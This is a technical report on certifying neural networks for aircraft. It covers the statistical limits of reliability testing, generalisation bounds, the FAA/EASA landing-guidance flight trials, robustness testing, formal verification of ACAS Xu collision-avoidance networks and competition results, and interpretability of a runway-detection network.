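Three billion hours is about 340,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli made the classic case that no testing method, however ingenious, can avoid the need for such long tests. They considered a system allowed to fail once in 10⁹ ten-hour missions, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait more than 1.1 million years on average to see a single failure, and even with 10,000 copies running at once they would wait 114 years.

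Butler and Finelli then examined the shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement with a *reliability growth model*. In an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 as testers removed bugs. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program was reliable enough. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. The extrapolation is even less trustworthy for a neural network, because retraining changes weights that affect nearly every image, and fixing one failure can cause others.

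Another shortcut is to test faster than real time. If a program receives one input an hour in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to about 32 years, or to 1.3 years at one input a day. Butler and Finelli set this shortcut aside because flight control software typically handles ten or more inputs a second. A network that processes stored images can be tested faster than real time, since a computer can replay a recorded approach very quickly. But replaying it produces no new approaches, so testing is limited by how many independent, labelled approaches the developers can collect.

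Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking what a person should believe after a clean test. Someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate, and treats all rates as equally plausible, should calculate the chance of a further t hours without failure as follows, where T is the length of the test:

chance of surviving t more hours = T ÷ (T + t)

After a system has run for 10,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of running another 10,000 without failure and about a 1% chance of running another million. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

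### What evidence from outside the test can add

The usual response is to accept this arithmetic and bring in other evidence. The "possible perfection" argument, which Rushby favours, is based on prior evidence about how the software was made. Suppose assessors are 90% sure before testing that a program is perfect, and it then passes 10,000 trials. Even if they assume the least favourable failure rate for an imperfect program, they would put the chance of failure on the next trial at about 4 × 10⁻⁶, compared with about 10⁻⁴ if they had started from ignorance.

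This reply doesn't work for the obstacle detector. Its requirement allows it to miss 2% of obstacles, so there is no prior confidence in its perfection for the test to build on. The argument is stronger for a network that replaces a known calculation, such as the Collins altitude function. An assessor could reasonably give some probability to that network always staying within tolerance, especially if engineers can prove it for all inputs.

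Another approach is to run several versions of a program and have them vote on each output. Butler and Finelli describe a system with three versions, each of which runs once a second and fails once in a million executions. The system's failure probability is about 10⁻⁸ per hour if the versions fail independently, but could be anything from zero to about 10⁻² per hour if they don't.

When failures are rare, testing cannot settle whether two versions of a system fail independently. Suppose each version fails 10⁻⁵ times per hour, and both fail together 10⁻⁷ times per hour, a thousand times more often than if they failed independently. A century of testing would probably still not show a joint failure. Knight and Leveson tested programs with failure rates high enough to measure. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if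 the versions had failed independently. Networks trained on the same images seem at least as likely to fail together. A more promising approach is to have simpler conventional equipment meet the extreme reliability requirement, so that the learned component only has to meet a failure rate that testers can demonstrate.

*Service history* can supply more flight hours than any test programme. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates 3 million hours annually, so one year without a failure supports a failure rate of about 10⁻⁶ per hour. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁹ would take a thousand such years. The count also restarts with each retrained version, unless the manufacturer can show why the old hours still apply. And if the detector misses an obstacle but the crew see it and go around, the miss may go unrecorded.

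Measurement is still useful at lower levels of criticality. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. This warning applies to learned components of low criticality, because testing can show whether they meet their reliability limits.

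### What a generalisation bound promises

EASA asks applicants for a generalisation bound of the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate is at most ε above the measured one". The probability is over random draws of the data.

The simplest bound applies to a model that the developers fixed before looking at the test data. It is the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality, which Pai used to choose a sample size:

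ε = √(ln(1 ÷ δ) ÷ 2n)

With 10,000 held-out samples and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points. The formula uses no information about the network, so it applies to networks of any size.

Hoeffding's inequality gives needlessly high limits when the error rate is low. If the model makes no errors on the 10,000 samples, the inequality gives an upper limit of 1.2% on the error rate, while the rule for error-free runs gives 0.03%. If the model makes 100 errors, the limits are 2.2% from Hoeffding and about 1.2% from an exact binomial calculation. An applicant with a demanding requirement should use the exact calculation.

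#### Using the test set more than once

If developers test k models and keep the best, they must replace 1 ÷ δ with k ÷ δ. For 20 models, the margin grows from 1.2 to 1.7 points, a modest increase. But this holds only if they settled on all 20 models before seeing any test results.

Developers more often look at a result, change the model and test again. The formula must then count every model they could have arrived at, including those they never built. If they learn only whether each model passed or failed, the possible sequences of results over 20 rounds could lead to about a million different models, and the margin rises to 2.9 points. If they see exact scores or study the failed images, the count is far larger and the margin soon becomes too wide to be useful.

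The usual protection is to keep the test set away from the developers. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo et al., 2021) recommends that a different team build the test set from the requirements. This also checks whether the requirements describe the operating conditions clearly enough for two teams to understand them the same way.

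#### Bounds from the training data

It would be convenient to get a guarantee from the training data and do without a separate test set. But training selects one network from all those that the weights could describe, so the formula has to cover every one of them. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. With 100,000 training samples and δ = 0.05:

ε = √((32,000,000 × ln 2 + ln 20) ÷ 200,000) ≈ 10.5

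A margin of 10.5 is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The developers would need about 4.4 billion independent samples to reduce the margin to 0.05.

Real networks generalise much better than this calculation suggests because many trained networks tolerate small changes to their weights or compress well, and so behave as if they had far fewer settings. Newer bounds try to use this. If developers could compress the network above to 10,000 bits, the margin would fall to 19 points.

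Balduzzi and colleagues reviewed such bounds in 2021. One bound guaranteed an accuracy of only a little over 5% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where the measured accuracy was 65%. Researchers have since tightened these bounds, for example by using part of the data to choose a starting point and counting only what the rest of the training changes. The newer bounds give informative figures in some cases where the older ones gave none, but they still fall far short of what an applicant needs. For the simple compression bound to match the 1.2-point margin with 100,000 training samples, the whole network would have to fit into about 39 bits.

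Balduzzi and colleagues therefore recommend deriving the numerical guarantee from held-out data. They would still use complexity-based bounds to look for *overfitting*, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on others. They compare the first method to running conventional software and the second to inspecting its code. Their advice is sensible, but it means that the useful form of EASA's bound is mostly a careful test with a realistic margin of error.

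### The landing guidance studies of 2019 to 2021

The best-documented attempt to apply this reasoning to an aircraft is a series of three projects with Daedalean. EASA and the company worked on the first, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), from July 2019 to March 2020, using a visual landing system as their example. They introduced the W-shaped process and examined what generalisation theory could guarantee. In CoDANN II, which ended in May 2021, Cima and colleagues studied a system that detects other aircraft and asked how to preserve a guarantee when moving a model from the training computer to aircraft equipment.

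The central argument in both is that if the data represent the operating conditions and the developers control the training, performance in flight should match performance measured during development to within a margin they can calculate. The FAA and Daedalean tried this argument on a working landing system between September 2020 and September 2021. They released the results publicly in May 2022, according to Future Transport-News. These studies are no longer recent, and the landing study was research that did not seek certification, but few later publications give as much detail.

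#### The system and its data

The system guides light aircraft towards hard runways in daylight, from 2 nautical miles away to 0.3 nautical miles away. Its only external sensor is a forward-facing camera that takes six images a second. One neural network finds the runway, and a second uses a crop of 128 by 128 pixels around it to estimate six quantities, including the point where the runway's edges would meet if extended (the vanishing point) and the angles between the runway's lines.

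Conventional software takes the runway's width from a database and converts the six quantities into the aircraft's position and orientation. A *Kalman filter* then combines each new estimate with a prediction of how the aircraft should have moved, which smooths out noise.

The team trained and validated the second network on more than 200,000 real images from 14 airports and 30,000 synthetic ones. People labelled the real images, taking about 20 seconds for each. The team set aside six validation sets of about 2,000 images each: one of random real frames, one of synthetic frames, three of whole approaches and one from runways absent from the training data. To save time and money, the team did not collect a separate test set and used the validation sets instead.

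#### What happened in the air

On 31 March 2021, the team flew 18 approaches in Florida in a Cessna 182, with FAA staff observing. On the first approach, to a runway in the training data, the system engaged at 1.9 nautical miles and stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track for most of the descent. The GPS was only a rough reference because it was uncertain by about 10 metres.

On an unfamiliar runway at Vero Beach, the system worked on two approaches, but on two others it also detected the parallel runway, failed to select the correct one and gave no guidance. Between airports, it briefly tracked a river whose two bridges resembled the ends of a runway.

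The second flight continued into dusk. The system worked on all three approaches to another unfamiliar runway despite severe glare, but it engaged later as the light faded. FAA pilots reported that in the evening they could see the runway but the system did not detect it. On the final landing, the light was well below the system's stated limits, and the system did not engage.

Some faults came from outside the networks. A slightly wrong runway width in the database made the system underestimate its distance and height. The system's prototype computer could look for the runway only once every 1.4 seconds, so it lost track of the runway in sharp turns. The team had also disabled the part that rejects unfamiliar images, because it was unfinished. The flights therefore tested a different configuration from the one the study describes. Eighteen approaches can reveal such problems, but they can't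 show that the failure rate is low. Even if all 18 had gone perfectly, the rule for clean runs would exclude only failure rates above about 15%.

#### The errors and the guarantee

On the training images, the second network's errors centred on zero. On unfamiliar runways, they were more spread out and not centred on zero, and the team concluded that the network had memorised some aspects of the runways it knew. The angle between the runway's left and right edges was among the quantities with larger errors on unfamiliar runways. A small error in that angle can cause a large error in the aircraft's estimated position, particularly when the aircraft is far from the runway or well to one side of it.

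The team then calculated limits on the average and spread of each error, measured in units of the network's predicted uncertainty. For the horizontal position of the vanishing point, the average error was 0.284, and the calculated limits on the true average were 0.255 and 0.313.

However, the team calculated these limits by assuming that a test set of one million images had given the same measured values. The largest validation set held only about 12,000 images, which would give a range of about 0.02 to 0.55. The team also excluded one runway because its errors were clearly biased. It disclosed both choices and presented the calculation as an illustration, but such a guarantee should cover new runways with biased errors.

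Collecting the million images would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and 20 people would need about six weeks to label them. The images would also not be independent. The team found that errors remained correlated for about three seconds, or 18 frames, so a million frames would carry about as much information as 56,000 independent ones, and the margins would be about four times as wide.

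The effective sample is even smaller for errors that last a whole approach. At about 90 seconds per approach, the million images would come from some 1,850 approaches. If no approach contained a dangerous error, the result would support a dangerous-error rate of at most one in about 620 approaches.

Correlation also weakens the last part of the argument. The team simulated how errors pass through the rest of the system by drawing a random error independently for each frame, and the Kalman filter removed most of the noise. But averaging 18 errors reduces their typical size by a factor of about four if they are independent, and not at all if they are identical. The team acknowledged that a complete analysis would have to account for correlation between errors.

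Another difficulty is that the limits assume normally distributed errors. The measured errors were approximately normal, but most of the deviation was among the largest errors, which matter most for safety.

#### Later work

EASA kept the landing system as a worked example in Issue 2 of its concept paper. In 2026, Paul and colleagues reported that their centreline networks performed poorly at night, as the dusk flights in Florida might have suggested. Their main aim was to develop a safety argument for a Level A system, and when they chose their example from four candidates, they gave no weight to how mature the existing verification evidence was. Their study therefore contributes more to the safety argument for such a network than to the evidence from testing it.

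### Conditions missing from the test

A large sample narrows the margin of error but cannot correct for conditions that the sample leaves out. Suppose a detector has an error rate of 1% in the tested conditions, and 5% of landings in service involve something the test never included, such as fresh snow beside the runway. If the detector fails on all of those landings, its error rate in service is about 6%. Testing on ten times as many images without snow would only make the 1% estimate more precise. Testers therefore also change the inputs deliberately to look for failures that a random sample would miss.

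#### Robustness tests

A *robustness test* checks whether a small change to the input causes a disproportionate change in the output. The landing study's sample requirements include a brightness range of 30 to 140. A tester could take an image with a brightness of 80, darken it in steps down to 30 and note when the estimated position moves by more than the safety limit. Blur, camera noise and raindrops on the lens can be added in the same gradual way. The altered images, like synthetic ones, should stay within the ODD.

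Balduzzi and colleagues left a general study of small changes for later, but they blurred selected parts of images. Blurring the runway nearly always caused much larger errors than blurring the background, which is reassuring. When they blurred one small square at a time on an approach to Buochs in Switzerland, they found that the network relied less on the runway's corners and more on the surroundings as the aircraft got closer. Comparing only overall accuracy would not have shown this.

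The main limitation is the number of possible changes. In a greyscale crop of 128 by 128 pixels, there are 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ ways to make every pixel one shade lighter or darker. Testers can try random changes to see how often the network fails under them, or use an optimisation program to search for the most damaging one. Finding a damaging change proves that the network has a weakness, but does not show how often a camera would produce that change. Failing to find one proves little unless engineers can analyse all the changes at once.

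#### Stress tests in simulation

Testers can apply the same kind of search to whole flights in a simulator. A *stress test* varies the wind, light, runway and flight path to make failures more likely, and developers then examine the failures it finds. Because the test concentrates on difficult conditions, the share of simulated flights that fail is not the failure rate in service.

When a simulator runs rare conditions more often than they occur in flight, testers can correct for this by weighting the results, as they do with extra images of rare conditions. Suppose low sun and haze occur together on one approach in 1,000. A simulator runs 10,000 such approaches, and the system fails on 200, or 2%. These conditions contribute 0.02 × 0.001, or 2 × 10⁻⁵ failures per approach, to the overall rate. Ordinary random sampling would have needed about 10 million simulated approaches to include 10,000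 with low sun and haze. The estimate still depends on how closely the simulated haze matches real haze.

Simulated tests need new scenes as well as new images. In the landing study, the team drew its synthetic validation images at random from the same collection as its synthetic training images. The network's errors showed no noticeable bias on these images, but were noticeably biased on real images of unfamiliar runways. A team that relied on the simulator alone would have missed the network's most important weakness.

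### Testing the component as a black box

The FAA has raised the idea of a standard for black-box validation, in which testers judge a learned component by its outputs without examining its internal workings. Such a standard would respond to the FAA's concern that the industry standard puts too much weight on the development process. It would also suit suppliers who don't want to reveal their training data or network design.

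To be useful, the standard would have to specify what counts as a trial, what counts as a failure, how to sample the operating conditions, and how many trials to run. It would also need a rule about resubmission, because if a supplier can keep altering a network until it passes, the test set gradually becomes part of the network's development. An independent organisation could hold the test images, report only a pass or fail, and replace the images after a set number of attempts.

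The runway finder illustrates how much testing is needed. Unlike an obstacle, a runway is present on every landing, so the finder could report a wrong position every time. Assuming one landing every two flight hours, the limits from the hazard classes give the following numbers at 95% confidence. The last column assumes 90 seconds per approach.

| Class of failure | Limit per landing | Clean approaches needed | Time on approach |
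|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 2 × 10⁻³ | About 1,500 | 37 hours |
| Major | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | About 150,000 | 3,750 hours |
| Catastrophic | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | About 1.5 billion | 37 million hours |

A company could collect 1,500 approaches, so a black-box standard could provide most of the performance evidence for a Level D runway finder. At Level C, a large fleet that already carries cameras might be able to fly enough approaches, but labelling every frame by hand to check the network's answers would take about 450,000 hours at the landing study's speed. Surveyed runway coordinates and precise position data could replace much of that labour. Even so, 150,000 clean approaches would be evidence for only one version of the network, at the airports and in the weather sampled.

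## Analysing the trained network

Testers cannot fly every possible approach, so some inputs remain untried. But engineers have every weight of a frozen network, so they can also study the function it computes. *Formal verification* is mathematical proof that the output has a stated property for every input in a stated range, but it only works for properties that someone can write as a formula. *Interpretability* research tries to find out what the numbers inside a network represent. It can address vaguer questions, such as whether a network relies on the runway or on the haze around it, but its answers are much less certain than a proof.

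### How a solver proves a property

A verification problem has this form:

for every input x in the region X, the output N(x) has the property P

For a collision avoidance network, X might contain every encounter with an aircraft 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and approaching, and P might be "the network advises a turn". X contains infinitely many inputs, so they cannot all be tested. A *solver*, the program that does the proof, looks for a counterexample, an input in X for which P does not hold. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it. If the solver shows that none exists, P holds throughout X.

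The difficulty comes from the step that replaces negative totals with zero, known as a *rectified linear unit* (ReLU). A ReLU is either active and passes its total on unchanged, or inactive and outputs zero. Once a solver fixes which ReLUs are active, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard linear programming can quickly check whether any input breaks the property. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

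Solvers skip most of the combinations by calculating bounds. Take an invented network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons:

a = max(0, x + 0.5)

b = max(0, x − 0.5)

y = a − 2b

Suppose engineers want to prove that the output y never exceeds 1.05.

1. The crudest bound treats the neurons separately. The value of a is at most 1.5 and the value of b is at least 0, so y is at most 1.5. This doesn't prove the property. It combines a value of a that occurs only at x = 1 with a value of b that occurs only when x is at most 0.5.
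2. A better bound puts a straight line above a and another below b. Over this range, a ≤ 0.75(x + 1) and b ≥ 0.375(x − 0.5). Substituting both into the formula for y makes the x terms cancel and leaves y ≤ 1.125, which is closer but still too high.
3. The solver then splits the second neuron into its two cases. If it is inactive, x is at most 0.5, so b is 0 and y is at most 1. If it is active, x is at least 0.5, which means the first neuron must be active too. Then y = (x + 0.5) − 2(x − 0.5) = 1.5 − x, which is again at most 1.

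The property holds, and the solver had to split only one neuron because the bounds made splitting the other unnecessary. If the engineers had asked for a limit of 0.9, the solver would have returned the counterexample x = 0.5, where y = 1.

Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' solver, extends the simplex algorithm for linear programming. It allows neurons to violate the ReLU rule temporarily and repairs them one at a time. It splits a neuron into separate active and inactive cases only after repairing it five times. It often needed to split only about 10% of the neurons.

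### From a decision table to 45 networks

Collision avoidance became the standard test case for these methods. ACAS X is meant to replace TCAS II, the system that large airliners carry. Its version for uncrewed aircraft, ACAS Xu, advises turns. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the full set of precomputed advice needs hundreds of gigabytes. The ACAS Xu table still exceeds 2 gigabytes after being shrunk by a factor of about 180, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

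An early prototype replaced this table with 45 neural networks of 300 neurons each, which together took up less than 3 megabytes. The system picks a network according to its previous advice (five options) and the time until the two aircraft are at the same height (nine values). The network receives the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five options: "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The system then advises the option with the lowest score.

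These networks suit formal verification unusually well. They are small, and their few inputs have a physical meaning, so experts can write down what the output should be. Testers could compare a network with the table at every point in the table, but an aircraft will usually be between those points.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
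| Advise a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching | 42 | Held on all |
| Advise a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and moving away more slowly than one's own aircraft | 42 | Held on all |
| Advise "strong right" if a nearby intruder approaches from the left | 1 | Held |
| Advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away (two properties) | 1 each | Both held |
| Switch from "weak right" to "strong left" for a certain nearby intruder | 1 | Held |
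| Keep the score for "clear of conflict" below a limit if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Held on 41, no answer on 4 |
| Never rate "clear of conflict" worst in that situation | 36 | Held on 1, failed on 35 |
| Never advise a strong turn if the vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer |
| After "weak left", with large vertical separation, advise only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed |

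*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes this work as proving ten properties, but only six held on every network checked. Katz and colleagues judged the 35 failures acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. In that case, the property was wrong. The failure in the last row was a real disagreement with the lookup table. Simulations had also shown it, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

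In 2017, the proof of the first property in the table took nearly eight hours of computing over its 42 networks, and the proof of the property about the score limit took more than four days. Solvers now settle these problems in minutes or less, as the competition results below show.

### Good advice that ends in a collision

Each of the ten properties concerns a single output. In flight, the network's advice turns the aircraft, which changes the next input, and the network gives new advice a second later. Engineers call this a *closed loop*. A network can correctly advise a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and still cause a collision, because the turn may come too late or the network may reverse it.

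In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backwards from collisions to try to prove that the closed loop was safe.

1. They round positions, speeds and headings before these reach the network, so that it can receive only a finite number of inputs.
2. They list every way in which two aircraft at the same height can be within 500 feet of each other. With steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, this gives 1,267,200 groups of collisions.
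3. For each group, they calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. They run the network on those positions and keep only the ones where it would have given the advice that leads to the collision.
4. They repeat this until no earlier position remains or the chain reaches a distance of 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), where the system first becomes active. If a chain gets that far, two aircraft could start out of range, follow the advice throughout and still collide.

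The assumptions favoured the system, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed every instruction immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed. The search still found collisions, usually within a minute, and they also occurred when Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks without rounding.

In one case, a fast intruder caught a slow aircraft that had begun to turn as soon as the intruder came within range. Extending the system's range might fix that. In a second, more worrying case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the network turned it back into that path. In a third, a few seconds before the collision, the advice switched from weak left to strong right as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input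 range for angle.

Random simulation would probably have missed many such cases. Bak and Tran simulated random encounters in batches of 1.5 million, the number used in an earlier evaluation of the system. A batch contained about 17 collisions on average when both aircraft were at the same height, but there was only about one collision in every 14 batches when the height difference was changing. In 150 million encounters at the same height, no collision occurred with the system's own aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

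Bak and Tran also used the method to prove the rounded system safe, but only for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, by checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. A manufacturer could use such a proof only if it installed the rounding step in the aircraft. The proof also checks for a collision only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second could cross the danger zone between checks, so a certification argument would need the continuous-time version that Bak and Tran consider possible.

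The results concern an early prototype and not the finished ACAS Xu standard. Bak and Tran also analysed only the networks, so it isn't clear which failures came from the compression and which the original table would share. A proof that a network matches its table would not help if the table itself gave dangerous advice. (Some designs keep a small table of correct answers for the inputs that the network gets wrong.)

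### How large a network solvers can handle

An annual competition gives the best picture of current limits. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes a round with eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The following year's report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), covers 13 solvers and 30 sets. The solver α,β-CROWN won both times. It automatically adjusts the slopes of its bounding lines to tighten the bounds (in the example above, a slope of 0.375 gave the tightest bound), and splits neurons when the bounds are still too loose.

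The table gives the best 2026 result for several kinds of network. A solver settles a problem by proving the property or finding a counterexample.

| Network | Weights and biases | Inputs covered by each problem | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu prototype | 13,000 | Ranges of distances, angles and speeds | 186 of 186 |
| Estimator of an aircraft part's remaining life, from Collins Aerospace | 60,000 to 262,000 | Ranges of sensor readings | 62 of 62 |
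| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of one brightness step in 255 to any pixels | 200 of 200 by one solver, 123 by the next best |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of image | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to any pixels | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |

Three solvers settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The property held in 139 and failed in 47. These failures are not necessarily all faults, because the competition includes the property whose failure Katz and colleagues accepted and applies some properties to networks they had deliberately excluded.

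Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the table has about 2,000 times as many weights as the small transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled all of its problems and only 123 of the transformers' 200. The range of inputs also matters, because a smaller range leaves fewer neurons undecided. The kind of arithmetic matters too. Transformers multiply computed values together and use functions that, unlike a ReLU, don't split into two straight pieces.

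The score of 200, achieved by a solver called ACT, also needs some caution. The organisers rejected ten of ACT's answers on other problem sets. The people who set the transformer problems had removed most cases with a known counterexample, so these problems would rarely expose a false proof. A faulty solver that always answered "the property holds" could have scored very well on them.

Training a network to be easier to verify tends to make it less accurate. One competition network, which sorts small photographs into ten categories, was trained to withstand changes of up to 2 brightness steps in 255. It classifies 84% of the photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66% stay correct under any such change. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8 steps, the figures are 57% and 35%, and neither network would be accurate enough to find a runway.

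A proof is also only as reliable as the solver. The organisers rejected one answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 955 from Agate, which had a bug in how it reported counterexamples. Some rejected answers were invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs, but an authority would still want to know why it should trust the program. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no rejected answers, although its developers produced it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Solvers would provide stronger assurance than a good competition record if they output each proof in a form that a small independent program can check. The organisers want to require this eventually.

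Most solvers model exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a property proved with no margin could fail on the flight computer. In 2026, the organisers had to create a separate category for counterexamples that broke a property only within a tolerance of 0.0001. Engineers should therefore prove a slightly stricter limit than they need and show separately that the installed code matches the model.

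### Properties that nobody can write down

"The other aircraft is 1,500 feet ahead" is a range of numbers. "The image contains a runway" has no formula, since if engineers could write one they would hardly need the network. A solver therefore can't prove that a runway finder works on every image of a runway. Most proofs about vision begin with a known image c instead:

if every pixel of x is within ε of the same pixel in c, the network gives the same answer for x as for c

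For the runway finder, "the same answer" might mean that no corner moves by more than three pixels. This property, called *local robustness*, is a mathematical version of the robustness test. A proof of it covers all the possible changes, not just the ones testers try.

The changes that the proof covers are tiny, however. At ε = 1/255, each pixel may become at most one step lighter or darker, which a person wouldn't notice. If the camera moves enough to shift the runway by one pixel, a pixel on the runway's edge may change by 120 steps, from grass with a brightness of 60 to asphalt with a brightness of 180. The proof then no longer applies, even though the picture looks almost the same. Images with rain, low sun or an unfamiliar airport differ even more from the known image. Proofs for 10,000 test images would cover only a very small region around each one, leaving nearly all of the operational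 design domain uncovered. If the label on a known image were wrong, the proof could also confirm a wrong answer as correct.

Researchers have tried to describe more realistic changes. Solvers settled 99 of the 100 problems in a competition set on indoor camera movements, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) addresses how a flat surface's appearance changes with viewpoint and includes a case study on a runway classifier. This is closer to the view from an approaching aircraft, because a runway is nearly flat. The method still starts from an existing image, so it can't cover a runway that nobody has photographed.

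Another approach replaces the camera with a second neural network that generates images. In a set of 60 competition problems about taxiing, this generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings, and passes its image to the network that steers. A solver can treat the pair as one network with four inputs and prove properties that hold over whole ranges of positions. Several solvers settled all 60 problems. But the generator, like any simulator, leaves things out, and the proofs cover only the images it can draw.

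Formal verification helps most when a network has few inputs and the right answer is known, as with the altitude function from Collins. For a camera system, it can rule out erratic responses to slight noise, but showing that the system recognises runways requires other evidence.

### Looking for runway features inside a network

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) examine what a landing network computes between its input and output. They accept that a full account of such a network is not feasible. As a more modest condition, they propose that the network should separate *content*, such as the runway's edges and markings, from *style*, such as colours and haze, and base its answer mostly on content.

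Their network finds the four corners of a runway. It is a vision transformer, which divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 square patches and turns each patch into a list of 384 numbers. For each corner, a final step gives every patch a weight and takes the weighted average of the patches' positions. This step has only about 1,500 adjustable numbers. The team kept it small so that the network would have to do nearly all the work of recognising the runway earlier, while producing the lists they wanted to examine.

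The network was trained on LARDv2, a collection of approach images from two simulators and two sources of satellite pictures. On test images, the median error was 1.9 pixels and the average error 4.4. The team notes that errors above two pixels can throw the estimated position off by hundreds of metres, mostly along the direction of flight. The network is thus a reasonable research subject, but far from a finished landing aid. It also needs another system to crop the image around the runway and, where there are parallel runways, a coloured square in the corner to indicate which one to use.

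A single number in a patch's list rarely has a clear meaning. The team assumed that meaningful features correspond to directions, meaning particular combinations of the 384 numbers. An algorithm called K-SVD searched for 512 such directions, which the team calls *atoms*, and approximated each patch as a sum of at most eight of them:

patch ≈ x₁ × atom₁ + x₂ × atom₂ + …

In an invented example, a patch might be 2.1 times an atom for threshold markings plus 0.7 times an atom for haze. Approximating patches this way captured more than 90% of their variation.

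To separate content from style, the team compared how often each atom appeared in the four image sources. Runways look much the same in all four, while colours and textures differ. An atom that appears in 4%, 5%, 5% and 6% of patches varies little and probably represents content. One that appears in 0.5%, 0.5%, 1% and 18% probably represents the style of the last source. The team divided the standard deviation of each atom's frequencies by their mean, which gives about 0.14 for the first example and 1.5 for the second, and labelled the half of the atoms with the lower ratios as content.

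They then tested this division in three ways.

- They looked at the patches where selected atoms were strongest. Content atoms responded to threshold markings, runway edges and the horizon, and style atoms to textures and drawing artefacts.
- They estimated how much the final step relies on each atom by multiplying its effect on the patch weights by its average strength. Content atoms accounted for 82% of the total.
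- They built a monitor that decides from the atoms whether an image contains a runway. It needed only 34 atoms, of which 78% were content atoms. Given one crop with a runway and one without, it scored the one with the runway higher 96% of the time.

The first test is encouraging but informal, since the team chose which atoms to show. The figure of 82% is harder to interpret. An atom that appears in only one source has a lower average across all four, so the measure tends to favour content atoms. The team also trained a second network from random weights instead of pretrained ones. It scored 80%, although its average error was 7.4 pixels, compared with 4.4 for the first. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a network is accurate. The monitor's task was fairly easy, because its negative examples showed none of the runway's corners. In service, it would be more useful to recognise images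 that show a runway but on which the network misplaces the corners.

### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

EASA distinguishes explanations used in development and later investigation from those meant for people using the system in operation. An engineer can spend a week studying the 512 atoms and use the results to choose new training data, and an accident investigator might do the same with recorded images. A pilot ninety seconds from landing needs to know whether to trust the guidance and what to do if it fails. The message "Runway not identified" is a good explanation for that purpose, but a list of missing atoms would only distract the pilot.

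The landing study is most directly useful to engineers and reviewers. In EASA's guidance for Level 1 and 2 systems, Valentin and colleagues identify three things to monitor in operation: the inputs (objective EXP-05), the outputs (EXP-06 and EXP-07), and the system's own representation of the situation (HF-01 and HF-03). They offer their atoms and monitor as evidence for HF-01 and HF-03. The monitor could also give the crew a simple warning, while a recording of the missing atoms would help engineers find the cause.

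EASA might not accept this evidence. "HF" stands for human factors, the part of the guidance about how people and the system work together. Showing that a network contains a pattern for threshold markings does not by itself show that the crew and the system understand a situation in the same way. The study is better seen as a proposal for meeting these objectives than as an accepted method.

### When an explanation is plausible but false

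A person chooses a name for an atom by looking at a few of the patches where it is strongest. The landing study had about 12 million test patches and displayed four for each atom it illustrated. An atom that seems to represent threshold markings might respond to any pattern of bright stripes, including a pedestrian crossing or a row of greenhouses. Its name would then be wrong even though it fit every patch shown.

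The division into content and style can mislead in a similar way. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that if all four image sources share a feature, such as clear skies, the method will count it as content. The same would apply to the neural network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter, because a link between cone shapes and helicopters would probably appear in every image source and so count as content.

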